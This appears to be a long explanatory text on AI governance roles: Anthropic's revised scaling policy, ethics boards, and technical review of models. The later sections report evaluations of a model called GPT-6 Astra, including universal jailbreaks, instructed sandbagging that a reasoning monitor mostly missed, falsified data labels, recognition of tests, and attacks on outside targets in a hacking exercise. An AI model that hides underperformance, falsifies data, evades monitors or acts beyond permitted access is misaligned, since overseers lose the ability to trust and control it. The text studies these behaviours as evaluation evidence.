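| 3.1, 2 April | Made clear that "double" refers to AI capabilities and not to researchers' productivity; stated that Anthropic may still pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2, 29 April | Let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
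| 3.3, 26 May | Reworded the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4, 8 July | Reworded the automated research threshold; required Anthropic to show fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, where previously all regular staff saw them |

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this as a binding promise to pause, which version 3.0 dropped.

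Anthropic's main stated reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research.

Anthropic gave further reasons when it announced the change. Thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, stronger models are available. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the strictest safeguards also required more than any single company could achieve. RAND, an American research institute, had judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

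GovAI also reports the argument that a company has an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so forces it into a very expensive pause.

GovAI's first reaction was rather negative. The promise had meant that Anthropic's reputation would suffer more if it released a model without adequate safeguards, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. Some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had never corrected the impression that the promise was binding.

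The promise was weaker than it looked, because an escape clause in the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protections. Partly for that reason, GovAI ended up fairly positive about dropping the promise. It thought doing so openly was better than keeping the promise and then using the escape clause.

That seems right as far as honesty goes, but the change also shifted the burden of argument. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, and anyone who wanted to loosen them had to point to a reckless competitor. Now it starts from weaker ones, and anyone who wants a delay under the policy has to show that competitors are either well behind or very careful. People tend to stick with the starting point when the evidence is poor and the launch is next week.

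Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that same argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

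### Reading the rule and deciding under it

The policy specialist explains what a rule requires, while the safety executive makes decisions under it and is responsible for the results. When the rule is clear, the two jobs are hard to tell apart because the executive mostly does what the specialist says the rule requires. The difference is easier to see when something happens that nobody anticipated when drafting the rule.

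The July revision dealt with such a case. Suppose AI tools now do much of a company's research and make progress twice as fast as it would be without them, but new ideas have become so much harder to find that progress is no faster than last year. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold. It reasoned that progress might continue at the same rate if other factors kept cancelling out the help from AI, whereas the rule is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement.

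A specialist could have set out both readings and explained which one fits the purpose better. Choosing between them goes beyond giving advice, because the narrower reading lets the company continue for longer without the extra measures. Anthropic's leaders proposed the new wording and its board approved it, so they are responsible for defending it. If the choice proves to be a mistake, saying that the policy team advised it would be a poor defense.

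The timing of the new wording matters. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the wording took effect. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The timing doesn't prove bad faith, since ambiguities tend to surface when a rule is about to apply, but it is a good reason for someone other than the drafter to be responsible for the choice of wording.

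Even careful wording could not have settled whether Anthropic had crossed the policy's threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written with a bot, reports that METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". But Ajeya Cotra of METR read the same policy and concluded that Anthropic did seem to have crossed the threshold, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on thezvi.

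On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, which Zinner quotes, the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

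Both statements can be true, but together they expose another gap. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a highly capable model. It is unclear whether the next report needs that review if the company has met the threshold on the basis of an expectation, but none of its current models has crossed it. A literal reading suggests that no review is needed, but the rule's purpose suggests that one is, because research is speeding up regardless of which model gets the label. A policy specialist can explain the problem in a page, and then Jared Kaplan, as Responsible Scaling Officer, has to decide. Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

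### When one team lobbies and writes the limits

A company's internal rules can become law. Anthropic says that the principles behind frameworks like its own helped inform early AI policy, and it points to laws in California, New York and the EU that require developers to publish such frameworks. A specialist who both lobbies and drafts knows that legislators may copy what she writes, which gives her incentives unrelated to how dangerous the model is. She has a reason to keep an internal limit vague, or easy enough to meet that the company wouldn't mind if it became law. If the company is ahead of its rivals, she is instead tempted to present what it already does as the minimum needed for safety.

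Anthropic's policy creates a further conflict. Anthropic promises less on its own partly because governments have not acted, yet it also lobbies those governments. A team in charge of both the policy and the lobbying could cite the lack of regulation to justify a looser limit while also deciding how hard to push for regulation. After version 3.0 came out, GovAI argued that Anthropic seemed to be lobbying less than its own reasoning called for. That criticism has had less force since November, when Amodei proposed legislation including compulsory audits and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

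The case for joining the two jobs is that it keeps a company's public promises consistent with its internal practice. Amodei presents his proposals alongside steps Anthropic has voluntarily taken towards the same principles. When he asks for a law that puts outside evaluators inside AI companies and legislators ask whether Anthropic has any, Anthropic can answer that it already has them. If lobbyists and drafters never speak, the lobbyists may promise safeguards the engineers have never heard of, or oppose a bill requiring what the company claims to do already.

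Anthropic has written part of this link into its policy. Its recommendations for the industry also guide its public policy work. If Anthropic judges the risk from the industry's AI systems to be high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to competitors, it must describe in its Risk Report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

To be consistent, the two groups need to share information and defend the same published text, but the people who lobby don't also need to set the limits. Someone whose success doesn't depend on any bill could draft each threshold, and lobbyists could comment on the draft and then have to defend the final version. Anthropic's change log lists what changed in each version and often why. If it also recorded who asked for each change, the board could see whether a threshold changed because of new evidence about the models or because of a hearing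 in Washington.

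## The ethicist and the ethics board

An ethicist judges whether a use of AI is right and fair to the people it affects, even when it is lawful and works as designed. A policy specialist can explain what the rules require, but sometimes no rule exists, or the company has written one to suit itself. The ethicist has to ask whether AI should be used this way at all, who is harmed by its errors, and what the company owes those people.

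Suppose the employer with the résumé scorer buys an extra feature that predicts the lowest salary each applicant would accept, and recruiters offer that amount. In a trial, the predictions come within 2% of what applicants later say they would have accepted. They are as accurate for women as for men, and both get the same average offer. No local law forbids the practice, and the employer sends every notice the law requires.

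The applicant who spent two years nursing a parent has used up her savings. The program correctly predicts that she will settle for less, so the employer pays her less than a colleague who does the same work. The technical reviewer has measured the program and the lawyer has read the law, both correctly. The objection is that the employer is using her need against her, and a more accurate program would help it do so more effectively.

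The errors also hurt her more than they hurt the employer. If the prediction is too high, the employer overpays one person by a little. If it is too low, she turns down a job she needed and would have taken for slightly more, while the recruiter calls the next applicant. An ethicist who found the feature acceptable might still insist that the employer tell applicants how it arrived at the offer and let them ask for another. An ethicist who found it unacceptable would tell the employer to remove it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports that several of the technology workers interviewed had encountered cases where the right answer was not to use AI for a feature at all.

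An interviewee in *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) defined ethics as "doing the right thing when the wrong thing is possible or easy and legal". By that definition, the ethicist's responsibilities change with the law. If a legislature banned salary prediction, for example, the company's lawyers could handle it instead of the ethicist.

### Where ethicists work

Some companies employ a staff ethicist with a broad brief. Chloé Bakalar spent six years at Meta, where she led the AI ethics programmes and worked their principles into Instagram and Facebook. She joined OpenAI in August 2025. There she mainly worked on ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI, and the debate over machine consciousness, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*.

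Other ethics staff review products alongside the teams that build them. They hear about a feature like salary prediction while it is still being planned, if the team remembers to invite them. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described a more reliable process, in which every product gets an impact assessment at the start of development. If the assessment identifies a "sensitive use", a committee must review and approve the product.

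The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) gives Adobe and Sony as examples of companies with an ethics committee. It defines such a committee as a body that approves and monitors AI projects, but then describes it as giving project teams "feedback and guidance" on their proposals. Those are very different powers, and a company can easily claim that its committee approves projects when it only advises on them.

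An ethics board can consist of employees or outsiders. Microsoft has a committee called AETHER that advises its leadership. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has had an internal review committee to oversee its human rights policy. Meta's Oversight Board, whose members come from outside the company, is powerful but has a narrow scope. It can overturn Meta's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram.

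### What ethics staff told researchers

Three interview studies from 2019 to 2023 describe the work from the inside. They are dated, since they portray the industry before chatbots became its main focus, but the pressures they describe come from launches, targets and reorganisations, which companies still have.

Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people from well-known technology companies with more than 1,000 employees and a sizeable presence in California. They also did ethnography, observing how people in the industry talk and behave at events and meetings. Most interviewees were "ethics owners", whose job was to get ethics considered across the company.

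These ethics owners worked among colleagues who broadly believed that talented engineers can judge moral questions well, that these questions have technical solutions, and that the market limits how much ethics a company can afford. The ethics owners partly shared these beliefs, or at least had to work within them. A checklist fits all three beliefs because engineers can fill it in themselves, it resembles a technical tool, and it is cheap. The authors worried that a completed checklist would give the impression that somebody had dealt with the ethics. For a program that predicts salaries, a checklist might include an item on whether it treats men and women equally, and the team could truthfully tick the box.

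*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports on 26 semi-structured interviews with people working on fairness and responsible AI projects in industry. Their most common problems were a lack of accountability, poorly informed trade-offs against performance, and misaligned incentives in companies that acted only under outside pressure. Some companies had begun to look for harms in advance and to adopt company-wide frameworks and metrics, but these practices were not yet widespread.

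Ali and colleagues spent about 40 hours in 2022 at talks, conferences and online seminars on AI ethics, then interviewed 25 people. Most were current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms, and four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. Ali and colleagues concluded that ethics staff had to act like entrepreneurs, persuading one team after another, because they usually met polite agreement but had no authority to require anything.

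Product launches were the first obstacle for ethics staff. Product managers controlled the time and money for fixing a biased dataset, and they worked to deadlines that senior managers had set with investors in mind. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when any serious objection meant a delay. One interviewee very rarely used words like "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead presented herself as someone who could help them make a better product.

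Company targets caused further trouble. A former intern's job was to show that a platform would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it, but he never saw evidence that strong while he was there. Engineers who received a tool for measuring fairness asked what score they needed, 80% or 85%, and often nobody could give them a number. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the personal relationships on which this persuasion depended, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

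Ethics staff face personal risk because they lack authority. An interviewee referred to as Dave had started his company's AI ethics work. He left because he expected to be the one who noticed a problem close to a launch and would have to become a whistleblower without any protection. He said people in that position were often too junior to make such decisions. Many interviewees thought the pressure was worse for staff from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. They mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google had made headlines.

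The same study hints that some ethics teams were almost unknown to their colleagues. The researchers contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. A director at another company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because each product team had its own standards and issues "rarely surface". Academics had publicly criticised that company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

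The three studies cover 68 interviews, and the same person may well appear in more than one. Ali and colleagues approached over 150 people, many of whom refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Unhappy staff may have been keener to talk, or the unhappiest may have signed the strictest agreements. The studies are therefore good evidence that these problems existed at several large companies, but poor evidence of how common they were.

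They also leave open whether clearer law would help. Ali's interviewees mostly wanted it, since a legal standard would give engineers the number they kept asking for, though some feared rules that fit every company badly. But Rakova and colleagues cite earlier research on corporate privacy by Bamberger and Mulligan, who found that companies facing vague outside expectations relied on the judgement of their own privacy experts, which gave those experts power. A precise rule on salary prediction would protect applicants but leave the ethicist with less to decide, which seems acceptable if the rule is good.

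More recent work has studied documents. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) analysed how OpenAI has used words such as "ethics", "safety" and "alignment" in public over time, separating texts for a general audience from texts for academics. This method can trace how a company presents ethics and safety, but finding out whether an ethicist ever changed a product still requires talking to the people who took part in the decision or reading their emails.

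### How to design an ethics board

A board of outsiders could relieve staff like Dave of some of the risk, because the company does not control the board members' careers. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) examine how a developer of advanced AI could set up a board that reduces serious harm. They think no single design suits every company and see a board as an extra layer of protection on top of other checks. Much of a board's value depends on who its members are.

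**Membership.** The company's directors can appoint the board's first members, or they can set up a committee to find them, which takes longer but lowers the chance of a bad choice. After that, the board should preferably choose its own new members, because a company that keeps appointing them can gradually change the board's direction. Schuett and colleagues would allow a member to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never because of how the member decided a case. They want the board to have technical, ethical and legal expertise, and to include people who represent the groups that technology has tended to harm. For example, a board judging salary prediction would benefit from a member who has recently been out of work.

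Outside board members depend heavily on what the company tells them. The company can withhold documents, send them late, or bury the important page in a very long file. Employees on an internal board find things out more easily, but senior managers can disband their board or make their jobs difficult. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board should cross-check several sources and get to know a few trusted employees. A board also needs time. The police technology company Axon's board had only two official meetings a year, plus contact in between, which is not much time to follow products that change every month.

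**Powers.** A board can advise the directors, review releases, assess particular risks, interpret the company's ethical principles or receive reports from whistleblowers. Each of these requires different people and a different amount of work. A board that the company funds year by year is less free to use its powers, because the company can threaten to stop paying. Meta reduced this problem by funding a trust several years in advance, which covers the Oversight Board's annual budget of $20 million.

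An external board can make binding decisions if the company agrees to this in a contract. Even then, the board cannot physically prevent a launch. If the company ignores the decision, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract, which a rich company may be willing to accept. An internal board can hardly bind the company. When Schuett and colleagues wrote, Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board that could make binding decisions. Other boards had to rely on publicity, resignations or employees' anger.

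Voting rules can affect how much a board achieves. If a board of eleven needs two thirds of all its members to object to a product, it needs eight votes. With three members away, the other eight must be unanimous, so a single member who doesn't object is enough to let the product through. If only the company can call an extra meeting, the board may not get to vote before the launch.

### Google, Axon and OpenAI

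Google announced an external advisory council on advanced technology in 2019 and closed it a week later. The council had eight members and was supposed to meet four times a year. Employees petitioned for the removal of two controversial appointees, and another member, Alessandro Acquisti, announced his resignation on Twitter. Schuett and colleagues say that the appointments contributed to the council's failure, and the quick closure supports that conclusion. The council never did any work, so we don't know whether Google would have listened to it.

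Axon's board lasted about three years and published two annual reports. In June 2022 the company announced plans for drones armed with Tasers, its electric stun weapons, for use in schools. It had not consulted the board first, and nine of the eleven members publicly resigned. Their reason is fairly clear, because they issued a joint statement and resigned in direct response to the announcement. It is less clear whether they objected more to the drones or to learning about them too late, and their reasons may have differed.

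The board members' main means of pressure was to resign, which can attract a great deal of attention but works only once. Afterwards the company can choose their successors. Later in 2022 Axon set up a new council to give feedback on a limited number of products from the point of view of racial equity and ethics, which is a narrower job than reviewing whatever the company plans to build.

Bakalar left OpenAI in July 2026, less than a year after she joined, and the company made no public announcement. The Financial Times reported her departure in August. One person familiar with her role told the newspaper that she had been OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and that the company had no replacement. OpenAI replied that ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" and that several research teams deal with it while building models.

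Bakalar declined to comment, so her reasons for leaving are unknown. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* called her the latest in a string of safety leaders to leave the company. She left in the same month that OpenAI admitted its agents had hacked Hugging Face, but the report gives no exact date, so she may have left before the admission. The report doesn't establish that she left in protest or that OpenAI pushed her out.

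What the company does without an ethicist matters more than why Bakalar left. She had told a conference that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that there should "never just be one person" acting as a developer's moral centre. OpenAI's reply sounds similar. But she was working as an ethicist when she said this, and a company can spread responsibility widely and still employ someone who notices when nobody has taken it on. The director who never consulted his fairness team also believed that every product team was looking after its own standards. OpenAI's research teams may do better, but an outsider would want to know who among them can delay a model over an ethical objection and whether anyone has done so.

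### The charge that ethics posts serve reputation

Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company exaggerates its interest in ethics to improve its image. For example, an ethicist may give talks, write principles and be quoted by journalists while the products stay the same. Some evidence from inside companies supports the criticism. An engineer told Metcalf and colleagues that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results". Another interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. A company with that motive has reason to hire an ethicist, but may stop listening to her once the scandal has passed.

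Ali and colleagues cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, 80% of whom had made recommendations that nobody carried out. The figure shows that companies often feel free to reject advice, as one would expect when it isn't binding. It doesn't show what share of advice they reject, since an auditor would count toward the 80% after a company rejected just one of fifty suggestions.

Defenders reply that advice can change products without a veto. Ali and colleagues call the ethics-washing view too simple, because their interviewees did win some arguments, particularly when teams consulted them early. An objection to salary prediction takes very little work to address while the feature is still an idea, and a product manager may be glad to hear it before she has promised the feature to a customer. According to Schuett and colleagues, DeepMind's review committee played a key role in the release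 of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

An ethicist's successes are also hard to see from outside the company. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. If an ethicist persuades her employer to drop salary prediction, applicants won't hear of it, whereas her failures may end up in the newspapers. Scandals alone are therefore a poor way to judge ethicists, but a company's claim of many invisible successes is not a good reason to trust it, because a company with none could claim the same.

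The charge and the reply are probably each right about some companies, and about the same company in different years. Ali's interviewees got results when they found a sympathetic manager and lost them when the manager moved. If the company logged each piece of ethical advice, who received it and what they did about it, the directors could see within a year whether the post had any effect. If the advice never delayed or changed a product, either the company was remarkably ethical already or the post was only for show.

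### Whether an ethicist should have a veto

Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a workshop during a large machine learning conference, and one recommendation from the workshop was to "create veto ability across levels" of a company. The appeal is clear from the interviews. A former engineer told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. With a veto, an ethicist could say no as part of her job, without having to find a vice-president to back her or risking her career.

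The main objection to letting the ethicist block products is that nobody elected her. Reasonable people disagree about salary prediction, and a defender could say that employers have always guessed what applicants will accept and the program just guesses better. The safety executive's veto rests largely on claims about how likely and how serious a harm is, which tests can partly check. The ethicist would often block a lawful product because she weighs fairness against profit or convenience differently from her colleagues, and perhaps from most voters. Her mistakes would also be hard to notice, since the people who would have benefited from a cancelled product don't know what they missed.

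But the head of product is unelected too, and if the ethicist cannot stop the feature, someone with a sales target decides whether it is fair to use an applicant's need against her. The lack of an election is therefore a reason not to leave such questions to any one employee, and to give the people affected a say, require reasons for the decision, and allow appeals.

An ethicist could therefore have the power to make a senior executive decide, while the final decision stayed with the executive. Under the same rule as the safety executive, she could halt salary prediction until a senior executive overruled her in writing to the directors. That executive would have to state under his own name that the practice is fair, and some executives would rather drop the feature.

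Binding power makes more sense for a board with several members and a well-defined subject, as at Meta. Even there, the company may want to be able to overrule the board. Schuett and colleagues suggest letting the directors do so only by a majority at least as large as the ethics board's, which would make the power hard to abuse. If eight of eleven board members voted against salary prediction, then at a company with nine directors, seven would have to vote for it.

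## The technical reviewer

A technical reviewer tests an AI system and reports what it can do, how it fails and how well its safeguards work. The safety executive and the ethicist depend on these reports because they can't work out how often a model's filters fail without testing. Some reviewers work for the developer or deployer, while others work for outside evaluators and do much the same job with whatever access their contracts give them.

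### From a feared harm to a written finding

The reviewer starts by choosing a harm and working out how the system could cause it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, suggests scenarios such as an AI system that finds several serious software flaws and combines them in a worm that spreads by itself. The reviewer then looks for the step that would be difficult for attackers without the model. For the worm, that is probably finding the flaws and turning them into working attacks, so she tests whether the model can do that. With the résumé scorer, she can measure how far the score falls when she adds a career gap to an otherwise identical résumé.

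Next she builds the test, which needs tasks, a safe place to run them and a way of scoring the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the tests and safeguards of the model it released in September, shows how easily a test can go wrong. On a public test called ExploitBench, Astra had to write attacks using 41 known flaws in V8, a program that runs the code in web pages. It scored 100%. But the flaws were old enough that they could have been in Astra's training data, and in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

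Tests can also leak information about their answers. In one biology test, models had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many did. A variable name in the test software contained "single_true", and some early versions of the model inferred from it that only one did. OpenAI has since retired the test, partly for this reason.

The third step is to draw out the system's best performance, which specialists call elicitation. A model may fail a task because it lacks the skill, but also because it refused, ran out of time or lacked a tool it needed. Attackers will keep trying after a failure, so the reviewer must too. METR recommends giving the model extra training and better tools, and letting it work until its results level off or the attempt costs as much as hiring a skilled person. It also recommends testing a "helpful-only" version, which has few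 or no safeguards against harmful requests.

How refusals are scored can determine whether a model does better or worse than experts on a test. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra got 63% right, well below the experts' 80%, but its score is 90% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. Its actual ability is somewhere between the two scores, and OpenAI uses the higher one to be cautious. Even so, OpenAI treats its capability results as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to use the model.

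The reviewer then attacks the safeguards. At OpenAI, the attackers looked especially for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer many different forbidden requests. Unlike ordinary users, they could read Astra's private reasoning and the rules its filters follow. One part of the automated search took about 200,000 hours of processor time, counting only the model under attack. The searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help write attacks, and OpenAI added countermeasures. Four private firms also tried and found none that met the criteria for a serious jailbreak. These results are good evidence that jailbreaking Astra now takes a lot of work, but OpenAI itself thinks that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind.

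After estimating the uncertainty, the reviewer writes the finding. She should state which version she tested, which safeguards were on, how many trials she ran and what she left out. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. It added that it had not tested whether Astra actually evades monitors, and made no claim about how well people can monitor the model overall. Such a finding may frustrate a busy executive, but she can see which question is still open.

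### Four kinds of technical review

| Kind of review | Question about the frontier model |
|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Can it write a working attack on hospital software? |
| Red-teaming | Can a determined person get such an attack out of it despite the safeguards? |
| Safety case review | Does the argument that it is safe enough hold together? |
| Monitoring after release | What are people, and the model itself, actually doing with it? |

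A capability evaluation measures what a model could do without safeguards, so the company can use the score to judge how strong its safeguards must be. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Without red-teaming, a company might withhold a model whose safeguards work very well. It also needs capability evaluations to know how much damage the model could do if a safeguard failed.

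A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument for the hospital model might be that it refuses 99% of requests for attacks and a separate filter catches 99% of the rest, so only one request in 10,000 succeeds. The reviewer checks both figures and then whether the two failure rates can be multiplied, which is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. If the same disguise gets a request past both, the true figure could be close to one in 100. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals in biology separately from its filters for this reason.

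METR would require a safety case before a company uses a model that can do much of its AI research. The company would have to argue that the model won't sabotage it or speed up AI progress unsafely, and both a governance board and an outside organisation would have to approve the argument.

Monitoring covers problems nobody anticipated. OpenAI runs a system that reads Astra's reasoning and actions while customers use it and can pause a conversation that looks dangerous. The system runs alongside the model and doesn't check each step before the model takes it, so harm can happen before it intervenes. It doesn't cover one of the interfaces that programmers use, and for some requests on another it can raise an alarm but not stop the model. A month without alarms is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have detected a problem.

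### The rule of three

Suppose a reviewer sends the frontier model 300 requests for attacks on hospital software, and the safeguards stop all of them. She may have been lucky, so the failure rate may still be above zero. She can do a short calculation to find how high it could plausibly be.

Let p be the true chance that a request gets through. The chance that the safeguards stop one request is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, the chance that they stop all n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

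(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials the upper bound is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true failure rate were 1% or more, 300 trials would turn up at least one failure at least 95% of the time. The probability that this model's rate is below 1% also depends on what the reviewer had reason to believe before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

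If people make a million such requests a year, a bound of 0.1% still allows for up to 1,000 successful ones. To show that fewer than one in a million succeeds, the reviewer would need about three million trials with no successes, so nobody can establish very low failure rates by testing alone.

### Why a clean test can mislead

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the reviewer notices every failure.

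Trials are often less independent than they look. If the reviewer rewords one request 300 times, a filter that recognises the first version will probably recognise most of the others, so she learns little more than she would from a handful of trials. Similarly, asking a model 400 questions three times each is less informative than asking it 1,200 different questions.

Real attackers also don't pick their requests at random. Once one finds a wording that works, they can reuse it and share it. The failure rate across all requests can then rise sharply from almost zero in an afternoon, although the model hasn't changed.

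If the reviewer notices only a fraction r of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(r × n). OpenAI told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra got wrong on purpose, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With a monitor that catches 11% of failures, 300 trials without an alarm give an upper bound of 9% instead of 1%. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it can hide such behaviour, not that it does so unprompted.

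Small changes in the situation can matter more than any of this. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. When the instructions explained what harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the falsification rate with those instructions is 0.015%, and the rate under the original instructions was about 11 times that bound. A reviewer who had run only the second version would have calculated her bound correctly but misjudged how the model behaves.

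A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. In Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it recognised the test in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and in 51% at the highest. Given this and the three days it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way. Running more trials would only produce a more precise estimate of how Astra behaves in tests that it recognises.

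A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited its use more clearly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the whole setting might be fake. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes this, the test exaggerates the danger. But AISI points out that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before real security incidents.

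A small test can also miss attacks this rare. If the true rate is 2 in 500, a reviewer who ran only 100 trials would see no attack about two times out of three.

### Where measurement ends: GPT-6 Astra

Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks on them without human help. A model is also "Critical" if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. "Hardened" means that the makers have added strong protections.

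On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI said it believed that Astra had.

The most direct evidence came from long experiments on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke into a web browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained unauthorized control of a hardened operating system in under 12 hours.

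Irregular, an outside security laboratory, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved.

These are measurements, and another laboratory could in principle repeat them. But no experiment can establish how many systems count as "many", or whether a browser is a "critical" one. A sceptic could say that a browser and an operating system are only two targets, and that Irregular's result counts against the label. A defender could reply that tests only give a lower bound on Astra's abilities, that OpenAI let it use up to 64 helper agents, and that it would be reckless to wait for another ten break-ins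 before strengthening the safeguards. Both can accept every number in the system card and still disagree about how much evidence to require, when wrongly applying the label delays a useful product and wrongly withholding it lets criminals attack banks and power stations.

OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which seems right given that difference. The label requires stronger safeguards, which are expensive, but it also advertises Astra's skill to security firms that might buy it.

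In biology, OpenAI does compare scores with numerical thresholds, but choosing them took judgement. One test for the Critical level asks a model to predict how small changes to a human protein affect its function. Astra scored 0.40, where 1 would be perfect. OpenAI had set the threshold at 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says the choice was difficult. If it had chosen 0.40, Astra would have reached the threshold on that test. A score below the threshold is also reassuring only if predicting the behaviour of a harmless protein is a good stand-in for designing a dangerous virus.

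Anthropic has had similar trouble. In the system card *Claude Fable 5*, it judged that its Mythos 5 model did not cross the threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the next version, found that the company's conclusion depended mostly on red-teaming in which the model failed to show strategic judgement or expert-level ideas. Somebody has to decide what counts as an expert-level idea, so such a test requires judgement well before anyone compares a score with a threshold.

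### Effective challenge

If so much depends on judgement, it matters whether anyone can dispute it. American banks call this "effective challenge", in which objective experts examine a model critically and get it changed where necessary. Banks need it because they use statistical models to decide things like who gets a loan, and the people who build a model tend to believe in it. The idea was central to SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter that was the main guidance for 15 years. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced that letter with SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which keeps the idea.

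The challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing and influence to bring about changes. The engineer who knows that the résumé scorer penalises career gaps has the expertise but not the independence, standing or influence.

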